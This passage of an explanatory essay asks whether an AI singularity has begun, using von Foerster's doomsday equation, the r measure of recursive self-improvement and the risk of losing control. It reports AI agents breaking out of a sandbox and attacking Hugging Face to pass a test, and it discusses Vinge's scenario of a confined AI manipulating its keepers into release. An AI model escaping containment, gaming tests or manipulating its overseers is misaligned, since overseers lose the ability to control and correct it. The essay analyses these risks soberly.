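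The value of p has more effect on how much warning people would get. When p is 2, ability takes almost two years to rise from 1 to 20, then only another 33 days to rise from 20 to 200. Someone who judged the danger by the first year would badly underestimate it.

### A singularity that was due on 13 November 2026

A famous equation of this kind reached infinity a few weeks ago. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. They had fitted a curve to 24 estimates of the world's population, from the time of Christ to 1958. According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the growth rate depended on the population raised to a power of about 2, so the equation was nearly the same as the one for AI with p = 2.

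The reasoning was also similar. Animals in a crowded space compete for food, so growth slows as their numbers rise. Von Foerster's group suggested that humans differ because they can communicate and work together, so that a larger population may be better at overcoming nature and may grow faster. In a simplified form, their result was:

population = 179 billion ÷ (years left until doomsday)

The equation fitted the past well and the next few decades surprisingly well. In 1994, halfway from the paper's publication to doomsday, Willms found that the real population was slightly ahead of the prediction. But the equation also required the doubling time to keep shrinking. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, but under the equation the doubling time had to fall to five years by 2016 and to only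 six months by late 2025. A year before doomsday, there should have been 179 billion people. The real figure is about 8.3 billion (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*), and demographers in dozens of countries now worry more about falling birth rates.

Von Foerster did not mean the exact day seriously. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that von Foerster chose his own birthday and that the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Von Foerster also did not believe the population would become infinite. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster expected some form of control to keep the population within bounds, and the 1960 paper discusses a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat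 for people.

The population equation had to fail by the date at which it predicted an infinite population. It failed about 30 years before that date, when people had fewer children than it required. A similar curve for AI would probably also fail before the singularity date calculated from it. That date is an upper limit on how long the trend can continue, and it doesn't show what will happen instead. The population equation's failure also doesn't prove that AI growth will level off soon, since the equation fitted the data for about 2,000 years before it failed.

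Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that population and technology once drove each other's growth. More people meant more inventors and better technology, which in turn supported more people, until population growth slowed in the 1960s and broke this loop. Alexander suggests AI could restore it, because a company could turn money into researchers by buying chips, without waiting for people to be born and grow up.

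### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, turn this possibility into a condition that researchers could in principle measure. They consider AI systems that do all the work of improving AI software while the number of chips stays fixed. Better software speeds up progress by letting the same chips do more research, but progress also slows as the easy discoveries run out. To find out which effect is stronger, they use r, the number of times the software's performance doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles.

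Suppose the first doubling of total effort takes a year. Each later doubling requires twice as much work as the one before, because the total is twice as large.

- If r is 1, the software is now twice as good and the AI researchers get through work twice as fast. The next doubling again takes a year, and progress is exponential.
- If r is 2, the software has doubled twice and is four times as good. Twice the work at four times the speed takes six months, and the doubling after that takes three. This is an explosion.
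- If r is 0.5, the software is only about 41 percent better. The next doubling takes about 17 months, and progress slows.

An r of 1 therefore corresponds to a p of 1 in the growth equation. Eth and Davidson argue from past gains in software efficiency that r could well be above 1, so progress might accelerate even without new chips. They also discuss two things that could slow it. Even the cleverest researchers need chips to run experiments, and each new model takes weeks or months to train.

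Companies have begun to publish figures on how much AI research AI already does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relied partly on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Claude's share of the work doesn't directly measure how much faster research has become. If the 26 percent is a share of the time the work used to take people, and Claude now does that part instantly while people do the rest as slowly as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if people spend a lot of time checking what it does.

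The research group Epoch AI measures the results of the research instead. Its Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests of AI models into one scale, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is ahead of the earlier trend and five points above the previous record, a gain that would take about four months at the earlier rate.

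Neither figure shows whether r or p is above 1. Companies have been buying more chips and hiring more people throughout this period, so faster progress could come from the added chips and staff. One score above a trend line may be the start of an acceleration or just a good model. The index also has no natural unit. Chalmers points out that an argument for an explosion may succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Similarly, a steady 14 points a year could mean steady or rapidly growing gains in research ability, depending on how much ability each point represents. To estimate r, researchers would need to know how much faster AI research goes when the AI systems improve and nothing else changes.

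Some critics think the singularity can't have begun because today's AI lacks the basic mechanism for it. Riemer and Peter (2026) point out in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* that a model's weights are fixed once training ends. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the attack. Making a better model takes another training run, which people start.

This is correct about individual models, but Good's argument requires only that each machine design a better successor, not that any machine change itself. Riemer and Peter make a stronger point when they stress that people still start and direct each round. Anthropic's figure supports this, since people led most of the work in August and supervised the rest. The loop Good described is partly in place, but it still needs people.

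Riemer and Peter also object that humans and machines can't be ranked on a single scale, so it makes no sense to ask when one will "surpass" the other. This is a good objection to Morning Consult's definition, but a weaker one to Chalmers's, which requires only skill at making better AI.

Marcus goes through the definitions and finds that none applies. He notes, for instance, that people could still shut AI systems down if they wanted to. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, a consultancy, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escaping the sandbox and losing control are part of the singularity, but that the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself, which did not happen in the attack on Hugging Face. These arguments are about control, so they don't count against the claim that a singularity has begun unless losing control is part of what the word means.

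### Singularity and loss of control can happen separately

In a reply to commentaries on his article, Chalmers defines a singularity as a rapid increase to superintelligence, in which each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones. This definition does not mention control, so a singularity and loss of control could both occur, either could occur alone, or neither could occur, without contradiction.

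| | People keep control | People lose control |
|---|---|---|
| **Singularity** | Each generation of AI designs a better one within weeks, but people approve every step and can stop the process | Each generation designs a better one, and nobody can stop or redirect them |
| **No singularity** | AI improves steadily, and people can correct or switch off systems that misbehave | An ordinary agent copies itself onto thousands of computers, or a city can no longer feed itself without its AI systems |

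The summer's incidents belong in the bottom left of the table. OpenAI's agents did many things nobody wanted, but people shut them out within days. The bottom right shows that people could lose control to AI that is no smarter than they are, because it is hard to remove or because they depend on it.

The top left case, in which people keep control of a superintelligence, is the most disputed. Good hoped for it, and Altman's essay assumes something like it. Live Science's definition excludes it, as does Ma's, in which AI surpasses "human intelligence and control". Under these definitions, it would not be a singularity. That seems unhelpful, because it settles by definition whether people could stay in control, which is the main thing they need to find out.

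The two events could also happen in either order. An AI system might escape first and then use stolen computing power to improve itself. Or the explosion might come first, and people might stay in charge for months or years before losing control.

### Why a singularity could make people lose control

An intelligence explosion and loss of control are logically independent, since either could happen without the other, but one could still make the other more likely. Smoking and lung cancer are also logically independent, yet smoking greatly raises the risk of lung cancer. There are several reasons to think that an intelligence explosion would make loss of control much more likely.

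Most obviously, people would have less time to check each system. Take the example in which p is 2, and suppose that a proper safety review takes six months. If reviewers start when ability reaches 2, it will have reached 4 by the time they finish. If they then start another review, the equation implies that ability would become infinite on the day they finish. A real process would slow down before that, but the reviewers could still be several generations behind. The company could stop and wait for them, which would keep people in control but give up the speed.

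Even without time pressure, the people checking a superhuman system would be less capable than the system itself. Some technologists had proposed confining such a machine so that people could use its answers safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. For every second the masters spent reading a note, the prisoner would have eleven and a half days to plan the next one. Vinge thought the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom.

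The thought experiment assumes that the prisoner wants to leave. An AI system might not have that goal, but the attack on Hugging Face gives some reason to think it might break out anyway. OpenAI's agents had no known goal of gaining freedom, and they still broke out of a sandbox to try to pass a test.

Mistakes could also build up over the generations. If AI systems design their successors, a flaw in one system's goals may pass to the next, and the people involved will understand less and less of the design. A 2 percent chance of a serious, unnoticed flaw may seem acceptable for one generation, but if every generation carries that risk, the chance of at least one such flaw over 30 generations is about 45 percent. At the pace of new models so far, 30 generations would take many years, leaving time to learn from smaller failures, but in an intelligence explosion they might take a few months.

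Competition makes this worse. Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a country that forbids it only ensures someone else gets it first. He thought strict safety rules built into the machine would fail for a similar reason, because they would make it less capable than machines without them.

Vinge probably overstated this, since people do sometimes hold back. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold after the attack on Hugging Face. Chalmers says a decision to prevent the research could stop a singularity altogether. But a pause by one company helps only if its competitors don't use the time to overtake it.

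There are also reasons to think people might stay in control. So far, each new generation of AI has needed weeks of training on very large numbers of chips, using a great deal of electricity. People own the chips and electricity supply and could withhold them. People would also have much more time for checking if r turns out to be below 1 or if experiments are a serious bottleneck.

Good hoped that the machine would explain how to control it. In modern terms, AI systems that are good at research could also work on alignment and monitoring, so safety might improve as quickly as everything else. But a flawed system might give bad advice without anyone noticing, especially when the advice is too complicated for people to check. A more cautious plan is to get as much help as possible from systems that people can still verify before building any that they can't.

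Altman's plan is to solve the alignment problem first, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman tries to convince readers that everything will be fine, when by default it won't be. They agree that alignment has to come first but disagree about how likely companies are to solve it while racing to build the systems.

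The risk of losing control would also depend on which abilities grew. Chalmers warns that an explosion in one ability increases others only if they are linked to it. A system that is brilliant at designing AI might be mediocre at deceiving people or running a company, and would then be easier to control than one would expect from its research record. So far, though, some dangerous abilities seem closely related to useful ones. Finding flaws in a program is part of writing good software, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face used the same skill to get out of their sandbox.
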